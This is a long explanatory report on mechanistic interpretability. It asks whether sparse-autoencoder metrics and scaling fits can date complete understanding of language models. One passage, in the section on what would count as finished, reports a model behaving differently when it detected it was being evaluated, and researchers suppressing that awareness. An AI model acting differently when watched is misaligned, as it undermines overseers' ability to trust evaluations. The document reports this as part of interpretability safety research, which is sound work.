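# Can progress metrics date the complete mechanistic understanding of language models?

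## What would complete understanding of a language model be, and what can be measured?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal computations of neural networks produce their outputs. Most research in the field now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. Developers can therefore see every step of a model's arithmetic and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

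Some researchers hope to close that gap entirely, and the timing matters to them. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written that the field might succeed before models reach "an overwhelming level of power". Researchers also publish scores that appear to show progress. Whether anyone can predict a completion date by extending the trend in these scores depends on what complete understanding would be and what the scores measure.

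### How a language model computes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its standard score is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, measured over a large body of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39 (own arithmetic, natural logarithms). A lower loss is better, but no model reaches zero on real text because human writing is not fully predictable.

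Between the input and the prediction lie the layers, often dozens of them. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer has two parts: attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update in a form that amounts to this:

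h′ = h + attention(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The parts only add to the stream, so at any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. A researcher can therefore ask what each part contributed. The network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training fixed, which stay the same for every input.

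Many neurons, the individual numbers in a layer, respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. If each neuron stood for one concept, full interpretability would only require characterising all the neurons and their connections, as Bereska and Gavves (2024) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*. The leading explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The overlaps cause some interference, which the network can tolerate as long as few concepts are present at once.

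Researchers have studied this packing in a toy network that compresses a long list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then reconstructs the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. But superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can come to mix concepts even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

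A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to undo the packing. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, used a version that fits in three lines. Write x for an activation vector and b for a learned offset:

- Encoder: a = E(x − b)
- Sparsity limit: z = TopK(a)
- Decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

The matrix E has one row for each entry, or latent, in a large learned dictionary, so a holds a score for every latent. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. Each column of D is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies the directions of the few remaining latents by their scores and adds them up to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts E, D and b to reduce the squared error between x and x̂. The largest dictionary in the paper had 16 million latents and was trained on activations from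 GPT-4. Researchers hope that each latent matches a feature, a direction that represents one concept. Training doesn't reward latents for making sense to people, so the method relies on sparse latents turning out to be meaningful.

A circuit is a set of such parts and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a repeated passage. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C and later A B again, so that C is a good guess for the next token. In a two-layer model with attention heads only, a head in the first layer writes each token's identity into the next position, so the position of C carries the information that B came before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer attends to that position and raises the probability of C. In larger models, the mechanism for the same behaviour is messier.

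### What would count as finished

Researchers have not agreed on an endpoint, and the candidates are further apart than they look.

One candidate for complete understanding is a full catalogue of the model's features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions "enumerative safety" as a goal that might require enumerating or understanding the entire model. An inspector could search such a catalogue for features related to deception, for example. But nobody knows how many features it should contain, because the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, and a sparse autoencoder's designer chooses how many latents it has. A full catalogue would also leave out the network's mechanisms, which are in the weights, because feature dictionaries describe only the activations that go into and come out of those mechanisms.

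Tracing every circuit in a network would show how it computes its outputs. Bereska and Gavves describe the field's aim as a complete specification of this computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode (a program written for human readers). Researchers have made some progress towards this for very small networks. For instance, they found that one small transformer does modular addition using Fourier transforms.

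Researchers can't check whether they have found a circuit for every task a chatbot performs, because no complete list of those tasks exists. They usually pick a task, assemble prompts for it and search for the parts of the model that matter on those prompts. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have deliberately chosen tasks that are simple to define, and cite experiments suggesting that a circuit can match the model well on average over a task but badly on individual prompts.

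Leo Gao (2025), also the first author of the OpenAI paper on sparse autoencoders, proposes a different standard in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay that sets the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao would judge explanations by whether the model still performs when it has to run on them. To test explanations of features, researchers write an explanation of when each feature activates, use it alone to predict the activations, replace the real values in the model with the predictions, and check whether performance holds up. For circuits, Gao suggests causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed circuit implies that the swap should make no difference. If performance drops, the circuit left something out.

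Gao says that neither test is watertight, and that no existing definition of full understanding is either. Every current technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* presents a method for training new models that are easier to interpret, and reports small, understandable circuits for simple behaviours. It calls the programme "a very ambitious bet" and says there is a long way to go before it reaches the company's most powerful models.

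Matching performance is a demanding standard, but an explanation can meet it and still be false. Two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal computations, and Barez and colleagues warn that an interpretable replacement may therefore contain circuits that the original lacks.

A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that anyone could hold such an explanation in mind, because a model inherits too much of the world's detail. The commenter added that looking up details one question at a time would not help, since a fully reliable answer requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. This objection seems strongest against the idea that understanding must fit in one person's head. It has less force against Gao's tests, which an enormous file of explanations could pass even if nobody had read all of it, as long as a person could follow each entry.

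A tool that reliably catches most problems would require much less than any of this. Amodei compares the goal to a precise MRI scanner, although his scanner would fully reveal a model's inner workings. The aims in *On optimism for interpretability*, a statement from the interpretability company Goodfire, include finding problems when they arise and tracing them to their cause. Sharkey and colleagues think that detecting unsafe reasoning may not require a description of the whole network, since even a warning sign that is only correlated with unsafe reasoning can prompt a closer look.

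Barez and colleagues give an example of what partial knowledge makes possible. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs that it was being evaluated, and researchers found a direction in its activations that they could use to suppress this awareness. They could then observe how the model behaved without it, even though they lacked a full account of how the awareness arises. Such a tool cannot easily show that a mechanism is absent. A search of a stand-in model may find no circuit for deception even if one exists.

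Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding covers this whole range. They define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs may never be possible, whereas a practical goal can be as small as switching off one habit. Complete mechanistic understanding has to mean something near the demanding end of the range, namely a human-understandable account of a model's internal computation that leaves no important part of its behaviour unexplained. This is closest to Gao's standard, except that somebody still has to decide what is important.

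### What researchers can measure

Many of the published numbers measure what is lost when a simplified stand-in replaces part of the model. The idea is not new. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an older forum post, judged the field to be far from ambitious success because its work failed to explain much of the models' performance. For a sparse autoencoder, unexplained variance is the mean squared error of the reconstruction divided by the error of always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the average. Loss recovered reflects the effect on the model's predictions. If a model has a loss of 2.0 when intact, 10.0 with the activations deleted and 2.4 with the reconstruction in their place, the reconstruction recovers 7.6 of the 8.0 points lost by deletion, or 95% (own arithmetic, invented figures). A compute-equivalent score converts the same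 loss of 2.4 into the fraction of the original training compute that would produce a model of that quality. The choice of score matters, since the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 scores 98.2% on loss recovered and 10% on the compute-equivalent score.

Other researchers measure how much of a model's behaviour they can explain. Barez and colleagues define behavioural coverage as the share of prompts, among those that bring out a behaviour, on which intervening on the components that supposedly cause it has more than some minimum effect. For attribution graphs, which diagram the influences behind one output on one prompt, the comparable figure is the share of prompts for which a researcher finds the graph's explanation satisfying. Both percentages depend on who chose the prompts. Coverage also depends on the minimum effect, and raising it can lower the score even if the model and the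 explanation stay the same.

Another metric is the size of the analysed model, usually measured in parameters. It is the easiest metric to plot against time and probably the easiest to misread, because "analysed" covers very different amounts of work. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues used activations from a single point five-sixths of the way through the network, on 64-token stretches of text. The account of induction in the two-layer model, by contrast, follows a mechanism from input to output. A chart of model size by year would still place the GPT-4 analysis far above the two-layer one.

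### What a date would need

To predict a year from any of these numbers, a forecaster needs comparable measurements over time, a value at which the work counts as finished, a justification for the shape of the curve, and a way to convert research effort into calendar time. If any of these is missing, the forecast is unreliable.

Comparable readings are scarcer than the volume of research suggests. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability methods use incompatible metrics, which makes progress hard to measure. Even a metric with a single name can be computed in different ways. Some researchers compute loss recovered against activations set to zero and others against average activations or noise, and the same dictionary can score differently on each. Under Gao's programme, researchers would also move to stricter metrics as they find flaws in the existing ones. That is sensible scientific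 practice, but it makes a trend line less useful, because readings on the old metric give little indication of how far there is to go on the new one.

Using the curve to date complete understanding also requires a threshold for what counts as complete. Zero unexplained variance is not sufficient, because, as Gao and colleagues observe, an infinitely large dictionary could reach it by having a latent for every possible activation vector, which would explain nothing. A threshold above zero requires a judgment about how much unexplained variance is tolerable, and that depends on what it contains as well as its size. The last 1% might be noise, or it might contain a rarely used mechanism that produces exactly the behaviour people worry about. If the goal is only a tool that detects problems, a different threshold is needed, such as a detection rate, and none of the three kinds of number includes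 such a threshold.

Suppose the unexplained share on some metric fell from 40% to 20% in a year. If the decline is linear, the share reaches zero a year later. If the share halves every year, it drops below 1% after a little over four more years and never quite reaches zero. If it is levelling off towards 15%, it will never fall below that (own arithmetic, invented readings). All three curves fit the same two readings. More readings would help mainly once they extend into the range where the curves separate. Until then, the forecaster needs an independent reason to prefer one shape. Levelling off is a real possibility, because Gao and colleagues found that their scaling curves fitted substantially better with a constant term for error that never goes away.

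Gao and colleagues' curves plot error against computing power and against the number of latents, not against time. To derive a date from them, a forecaster has to estimate how much computing power and skilled labour interpretability will receive each year, and how much of the labour AI systems will take over. Those estimates depend on budgets and priorities as much as on science, and only one of the six research orientations that Barez and colleagues distinguish has complete understanding as its defining aim. Larger language models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same error when the number of active latents is held constant. So even if a forecast for today's most capable model proves correct, the frontier models of the forecast year could remain unexplained.

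## How much performance is lost when a sparse dictionary stands in for a model's activations?

Researchers usually test a sparse dictionary by running the language model on the dictionary's reconstructions of its activations. They give the model text held out from the dictionary's training. At one layer, they pass every activation x through the sparse autoencoder and replace it with the reconstruction x̂, and the remaining layers compute as usual. They then compare the model's cross-entropy loss with that of the unmodified model on the same text. The loss rises if the dictionary has dropped something that the later layers need.

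All the other layers stay unchanged, so the test measures how much of the information at one point in the network is preserved when only a few active latents represent it.

### The scores and how they relate

Write L_intact for the loss of the untouched model, L_recon for the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero for the loss with that layer's activations set to zero. The usual scores are then:

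- Unexplained variance = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the mean activation
- Added cross-entropy = L_recon − L_intact
- Loss recovered = (L_zero − L_recon) ÷ (L_zero − L_intact)
- Compute-equivalent score = C_recon ÷ C, where C is the subject model's training compute and C_recon is the compute that would give a loss of L_recon

Researchers can compute unexplained variance from the activations alone, but for the other three measures they have to run the rest of the model. Some researchers also report the KL divergence, which compares the full list of next-token probabilities before and after the swap. It reflects changes that cancel out in an average loss, such as when the altered model does better on some tokens and worse on others.

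A dictionary that reconstructs activations more accurately usually harms the model less, but reconstruction error does not reliably predict the harm. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and added cross-entropy among dictionaries that had the same number of active latents and differed only in size. The pattern did not hold across token positions. In the small model GPT-2, the first token of a text had a lower relative error than other positions, yet substituting the reconstruction damaged the prediction more there. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. When they raised the number of active latents from 80 to 160, the model's loss generally improved while the explained variance barely moved, so the amount of progress a chart shows can depend on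 which score it uses.

### One dictionary, 98.2% and 10%

OpenAI's dictionary for one layer of GPT-4 scores 98.2% on loss recovered and 10% on the compute-equivalent measure, so the work can look nearly finished or at an early stage depending on the metric. Gao and colleagues put the 98.2% in a footnote, "for completeness", and OpenAI's public summary, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), gives only the comparison with a model trained on "roughly 10x less compute".

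The figures differ so much because of the zero point used for loss recovered. Gao and colleagues object that deleting the residual stream raises the loss so far that even a very poor account of the model's behaviour scores highly. If researchers set the stream to zero at every position five-sixths of the way through the network, the last sixth has essentially no information about the text and must make much the same prediction everywhere. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a loss of about 11.5 nats, the unit of loss under natural logarithms (own arithmetic). A reconstruction that conveys little more than the current word and the rough topic would close most of the gap between that loss and a working model's.

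An example with assumed inputs shows the size of the effect. Suppose the intact loss is 2.00 nats and the loss after deletion is 12.00, a gap of 10.00. Recovering 98.2% of the gap leaves 0.18 nats, so the loss with the reconstruction is 2.18. Suppose also that loss falls as training compute to the power 0.05, so that L is proportional to C^(−0.05). The compute that separates the two losses is then

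(2.18 ÷ 2.00)^(1/0.05) = 1.09^20 ≈ 5.6

The intact model therefore represents about 5.6 times as much compute as the model with the reconstruction, which gives a compute-equivalent score of about 18%. The same assumptions turn other values of loss recovered into the following scores (own arithmetic throughout):

| Loss recovered | Loss with reconstruction (nats) | Compute gap | Compute-equivalent score |
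|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.00 | 3,300 times | 0.03% |
| 95% | 2.50 | 87 times | 1.2% |
| 98.2% | 2.18 | 5.6 times | 18% |
| 99% | 2.10 | 2.7 times | 38% |
| 99.9% | 2.01 | 1.1 times | 91% |

On these assumptions, substituting a dictionary that recovers 90% of the loss would make the model perform as if it had received only a tiny fraction of its training. Nearly all the differences that matter occur above 98% recovery.

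The example gives 18% where OpenAI measured 10%, but a modest change to the inputs, such as an exponent of 0.037 or a loss of 15.6 nats after deletion, would remove the discrepancy (own arithmetic). The two published figures are therefore consistent with each other. However, the conversion depends heavily on the assumed curve. The same 0.18 nats corresponds to a compute gap of 8.6 times with an exponent of 0.04, but 4.2 times with an exponent of 0.06.

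Later measurements of loss recovered fall in the same narrow range. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one group of dictionaries recovered 99.5% after training on 5 million randomly selected tokens and 99.7% after training on 500 million. The hundredfold increase in data raised loss recovered by only 0.2 points, but with the losses assumed above, the compute-equivalent score would rise from 61% to 74% (own arithmetic). These dictionaries also used about 1,700 and 1,900 active latents per token, so they were hardly sparse. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions in the activation.

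Replacing the zeros with the average activation wouldn't solve the problem, because the later layers would still receive the same vector at every position. If that raised the loss to 8.00 nats instead of 12.00, the dictionary in the example would score 97.0% instead of 98.2% (own arithmetic, assumed inputs). Which part of the model researchers delete matters more. Anthropic also used deletion as the baseline for its 2023 dictionaries for a one-layer model, but those dictionaries replaced the MLP's activations, and deleting an MLP leaves the rest of the residual stream in place. If deleting an MLP raised the loss by only 0.50 nats, a reconstruction that added 0.18 nats would score 64%, even though it would harm the model's predictions as much as in the GPT-4 example (own arithmetic, assumed inputs).

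Added cross-entropy avoids the baseline problem but, as Gao and colleagues say, a raw loss figure is hard to interpret. An extra 0.18 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 16% (own arithmetic). Whether that is a lot depends on how good the model was to begin with. On the assumed curve, 0.18 nats corresponds to a 5.6-fold difference in compute for the model with an intact loss of 2.00 nats, but a 3.2-fold difference for a weaker model at 3.00.

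If dictionaries kept adding the same loss while the subject models improved, the compute-equivalent score would fall, which matters for extrapolating it. That fall is arguably appropriate for a measure of how well people understand the best models, but it wouldn't show that the dictionaries themselves had become worse.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 10% measurement, and the main evaluations of open dictionaries in 2025 and 2026 use the other scores. This is probably because a compute-equivalent score requires a curve of loss against training compute for models built the same way as the one being studied. OpenAI had a series of smaller models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, but outside researchers seldom have such a series.

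### Several quantities called unexplained variance

Researchers compute unexplained variance in ways that can give quite different values for the same dictionary, even though the formula seems less open to dispute than measures that involve deletion or a scaling curve.

Papers also differ in the formula they use to measure reconstruction quality. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, define explained variance as 1 − Var(x − x̂) ÷ Var(x), with the variances summed over all dimensions. The average squared error equals the variance of the error plus the squared length of the average error, and this definition leaves out the second term. A reconstruction that missed every activation by the same vector would therefore count as perfect under this definition but not under the usual one. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses ‖h − ĥ‖ ÷ ‖h‖ for an activation h and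 its reconstruction ĥ, without squaring the lengths or subtracting a mean. On a single activation, an error of 0.30 by that measure becomes 0.09 when squared (own arithmetic), so a reader who overlooks the convention could overestimate the error more than threefold.

The treatment of unusually large activations has a much bigger effect. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation vector to length one before training or scoring a dictionary, so that each token counts equally. Without this step, long vectors dominate the average. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the vectors at the first position are more than ten times as long as those elsewhere, so one first token has the weight of over a hundred ordinary tokens once the lengths are squared (own arithmetic). Other teams leave some tokens out. The Qwen Team filtered out activations of extreme length when training *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite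 of dictionaries for Alibaba's models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues masked special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, when scoring *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a suite from Google for its Gemma 3 models.

Early layers in many language models write a few enormous values into the residual stream, which later attention heads use as a default target for their attention. These values tend to lie along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that this direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they examined.

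Sparse autoencoders reconstruct that direction almost perfectly. If w is its share of the variance, then total unexplained variance splits into two parts:

total = w × (share missed along that direction) + (1 − w) × (share missed everywhere else)

The first part is close to zero, so the unexplained share of the variance everywhere else is about 1 ÷ (1 − w) times the reported unexplained total. Delisle and Tan checked this approximation on nine models, and it held to within 0.2%. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, which is about 890 times the overall unexplained share. The formula then implies that the dominant direction holds roughly 99.9% of the variance (own arithmetic). Most of what distinguishes one text from another is presumably in the remaining 0.1%.

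Leaving out the first token helps only in some models. When Delisle and Tan did this, the dominant direction's share dropped from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. For Gemma Scope 2, they found that the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the total unexplained share, a modest correction by comparison.

When the dominant direction was removed before training and added back to the output, the dictionaries raised the model's loss by up to 44% less at the same sparsity. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models tested. So part of the shortfall came from the training method, but only a small part for most of the models.

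Keeping only the 64 directions of greatest variance is a tougher baseline than predicting the mean. The standard dictionaries beat both this baseline and an adaptive version of it with 64 active latents. They still left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

### Readings since 2024

The table puts the main readings in date order. "Alive" latents are those that activated at least once in 10 million tokens.

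| Year | Subject model and layer | Dictionary | Reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million latents, 12 million of them alive | Contained features for about 60% of London's boroughs | Gao and colleagues; O'Neill and colleagues |
| 2024 | GPT-4, residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million latents, fixed number active | Loss recovered 98.2%; compute-equivalent score 10% | Gao and colleagues |
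| 2025 | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), residual stream, layer 20 | 16,000 to 1 million latents, 20 to about 650 active | Explained variance on medical text about 15–20% higher than for general dictionaries | O'Neill and colleagues |
| 2025 | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B), all layers, three places in each | 16,000 to 1 million latents, 10 to 150 active | Added cross-entropy highest in the residual stream; unexplained variance similar in all three places | McDougall and colleagues |
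| 2026 | Qwen3-1.7B, all layers, three places in each | 16,000 or 65,000 latents, 80 or 160 active | Added cross-entropy generally improves with more active latents; explained variance barely changes | He and colleagues |
| 2026 | GPT-2, residual stream, middle layer | 4 latents per dimension, 64 active | Explained variance 99.6% in total, 86% outside the dominant direction | Delisle and Tan |
| 2026 | Qwen-2.5-7B, residual stream, middle layer | 4 latents per dimension, 64 active | Explained variance 99.96% in total, 67% outside the dominant direction | Delisle and Tan |

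The last two rows are comparable because the same researchers used the same recipe and formula for both. The usual figure, total explained variance, is misleading here because it ranks the dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B above the one for GPT-2, even though the Qwen dictionary is clearly worse outside the dominant direction.

The Gemma 2 row comes closest to a comparison over time. O'Neill and colleagues used the same models, layer and dictionary sizes as Google's original 2024 Gemma Scope suite, and their dictionaries explained more variance at every level of sparsity. But they trained their dictionaries only on medical text and tested them on the same kind of text, so the improvement came from narrowing what the dictionaries had to cover. That may be a good way to build a tool for hospitals, but it isn't evidence that researchers were getting closer to covering everything a model does.

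The Claude 3 Sonnet figure measures feature coverage, not reconstruction. The model could name every London borough when asked, but its dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. This shows what is missing more concretely than a percentage of variance does, but it can't be put on the same scale as the other rows.

Results for Gemma Scope 2 and He and colleagues' dictionaries are hard to compare directly because the models and text differ, even though both teams used the same type of sparse autoencoder and measured added cross-entropy on stretches of 1,024 tokens. The teams also found the largest losses in different parts of the network. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues found more added loss in the residual stream than in the outputs of the MLPs or attention heads, whereas He and colleagues found that dictionaries for attention outputs did worst. Depth had no consistent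 effect either. In Qwen3-1.7B, recovery was good in the first two layers, fell sharply in the next few and then gradually improved. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the damage to predictions grew with every layer. A result from a middle layer therefore can't be adjusted to match one from five-sixths of the way through the network.

The length of the text matters too. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the model's activations carry more information by then. Their GPT-4 dictionary, which was tested on 64-token passages, might well have scored lower on passages of 1,024 tokens.

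No two rows from different years use the same subject model, metric and text, apart from the comparison built into the Gemma 2 row. A trend line from 98.2% in 2024 to 99.96% in 2026 would be meaningless, because the first number is a share of lost performance in GPT-4 and the second is a share of variance in a much smaller model.

### Replacing more than one layer

Each of these scores measures the effect of one replacement at a time. When GPT-4 runs with the dictionary in place, the original network still computes everything before and after that layer. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of the method, because researchers would still need to find out how the model computes the features and how later layers use them. An account of the whole model would have to remain accurate with activations replaced throughout the network, and the errors from those replacements would interact.

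When researchers replace the output of every MLP, the errors add up in the residual stream because each layer adds its output to that stream. If the errors from n layers are the same size, the total squared error is n times that of a single layer when the errors are unrelated, and n² times when they all point in the same direction (own arithmetic). Errors might also cancel in some cases.

Each layer after the first replacement also receives input that already contains an error, so its MLP and dictionary process activations that differ from those they were trained on. The later dictionary may remove part of the earlier error, which would help, or encode it as if it were a real feature and pass it on.

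Under the loss curve assumed in the GPT-4 example, a model with ten replacements that each added 0.18 nats would have a loss of 3.80 if the losses simply added up. That is the loss expected from a model trained with about 380,000 times less compute than the intact model (own arithmetic). The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the losses may not add up. Training can also reduce the damage. McDougall and colleagues finished training some of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with a short phase whose objective included the KL divergence of the model's predictions as well as the reconstruction error. Even so, a single layer's score doesn't determine how the model will perform with many layers replaced, so researchers have to make the replacements together and measure the result.

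## Do larger dictionaries bring the unexplained part to zero?

Larger dictionaries leave less of a model's activations unexplained, but in the most detailed published fits, from OpenAI's work on GPT-4, the error levels off well above zero. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on the same layer and fitted formulas relating unexplained variance to the resources used. The fits improved when they included a constant term, which represents the error that would remain however large the dictionary became.

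### The fit for GPT-4

In one series of experiments, the researchers sought the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of computing power, even when a longer training run would have improved the dictionary further. They obtained

unexplained variance = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute spent on the dictionary divided by the compute spent on GPT-4's pretraining, the main phase of training in which the model learned to predict text. The floor is 0.09. The other term shrinks as C grows, but slowly (own arithmetic from the fit):

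| C | Part above the floor | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−9 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 10^−7 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 10^−5 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 1 (far outside the data) | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The experiments used roughly a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. At C = 1, training a dictionary for one layer would take as much compute as OpenAI used to pretrain the entire model, and about 15% of the variance would still be unexplained.

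Halving the part above the floor takes about 3,800 times as much compute (2^(1/0.084)). Bringing the total unexplained part down to 0.10 would take about 800 million times GPT-4's pretraining compute (own arithmetic). At that rate, the floor's exact value hardly affects how close to it anyone could get in practice.

### The floor depends on how many latents are active

In another series, Gao and colleagues trained each dictionary to convergence, the point at which further training barely reduces the error. They varied both the number of latents, n, and the number active on each token, k. The joint fit, with natural logarithms, is

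unexplained variance = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second exponential is the floor, which depends on the number of active latents (k) but not on the size of the dictionary (n). With 32 active latents, the formula reduces to about 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20, so even an infinitely large dictionary would leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained. The table gives the values for three levels of sparsity, calculated for this report from the fit.

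| Active latents | Floor | Growth in dictionary size that halves the part above the floor | Unexplained variance, 100,000 latents | Unexplained variance, 1 billion latents (far outside the data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.20 | 71 times | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 128 | 0.18 | 23 times | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.16 | 12 times | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Allowing more active latents lowers the floor and makes the unexplained part shrink faster as the dictionary grows. But a sixteenfold increase in active latents reduces the floor by only about 0.04. The researchers also restrict the formula to small values of k, the number of active latents, so nobody can use it to calculate how many would remove the floor.

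The two fits are hard to reconcile. A converged dictionary should reconstruct activations at least as well as one whose training stopped early, yet the converged series levels off at 0.16 to 0.20 and the other at 0.09. The series may have used different numbers of active latents, but that can't explain the gap, because the joint formula gives a floor of 0.09 only with about 360,000 latents active on every token (own arithmetic), and the researchers tested 32 to 512. The converged series also omits the largest dictionary, which had the 10% compute-equivalent score, because OpenAI lacked the compute to finish training it. Both floors are extrapolations, and the gap between them gives some idea of their uncertainty.

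### Doubts about the curves

Gao and colleagues say that comparing error across dictionary sizes is unfair. A larger dictionary can convey more information with the same number of active latents because there are more latents to choose from. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 410 bits in a dictionary of 100,000 and about 630 bits in a dictionary of 10 million (own arithmetic). Some of the drop in error may therefore come from a looser limit on information. Gao and colleagues also call the compute-based approach "arguably unprincipled" because people want the latents themselves, not the reconstructions.

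"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" gives a reason to doubt that one of its own trends can continue. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents in the dictionary. If tokens kept growing more slowly than latents, the number of tokens from which each latent could learn would approach zero. At some point, the data needed must grow in proportion to the dictionary's size, and training larger dictionaries would then take more compute than the trend suggests.

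Larger subject models in the GPT-4 series needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. They also had a worse scaling exponent, so each further increase in dictionary size reduced the error by less. A curve fitted to GPT-4 is therefore probably optimistic for later and larger models of the same kind.

Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor, because an infinitely large dictionary could reach zero error. They say they don't fully understand why adding a constant to represent one improves the fit. They hypothesize that activations contain a spectrum of components, some with much less structure than others. To see how the least structured kind would behave, they trained dictionaries on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions. The error fell as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for real activations of a similar dimension from GPT-2 small.

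Halving the error takes a dictionary about 14 times as large if the exponent is 0.26, and about 34 million times as large if it is 0.04 (own arithmetic). Over the few orders of magnitude that researchers can test, an error component that shrinks this slowly would look much like a constant. So the floor in the formula could be an error that larger dictionaries would eventually remove, but only at sizes too large to train in practice.

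A formula without a floor can also fit well. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports power laws in dictionary size, with exponents from 0.12 to 0.18, for vectors that summarise scientific abstracts. These text embeddings differ from a language model's internal activations, and a good fit over a limited range doesn't rule out a floor at larger dictionary sizes.

### What the leftover error contains

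Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector x − x̂ to find out what the dictionaries were missing. They used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and 329 dictionaries from two public suites, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens, discarded the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activation vectors.

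They then fitted linear regressions to predict the error from the original activation x, and tested them on tokens not used in the fitting. The regressions typically predicted more than 90% of the variation in the error's squared length, with a range of 70% to 95% across dictionaries. They predicted about half of the variation in the error vector itself, but this ranged from 15% to 72% and was lower for larger dictionaries. The size of the error on individual tokens was also predictable from one dictionary to another, with larger dictionaries mostly doing badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

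A linear regression can predict the error if the dictionary misses whole directions in the activations, including those of features it hasn't learned yet. Neither the reconstruction nor the predicted error captures the remainder, which the researchers call nonlinear error. At the middle layers of the two Gemma models, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew over multiple orders of magnitude at a fixed sparsity, while the linearly predictable error shrank. At the other layers they examined, nonlinear error also fell somewhat, but Gemma Scope has few dictionaries there and the trend is uncertain.

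Engels and colleagues offer a model of the error with three parts:

error = features not yet learned + dense content + error introduced by the dictionary

Larger dictionaries reduce the error from features that smaller ones miss, but they may leave two other sources of error largely untouched, and those would set a floor. One is dense content, which is anything in the activations that isn't a sparse combination of features, such as noise. The other is error the dictionary introduces when it gets the directions or strengths of its active latents wrong. When the researchers extended the trend in total error for layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, it levelled off above the nonlinear part of the error. This suggests that even a very large dictionary would leave some linearly predictable error, which they attribute to dense content.

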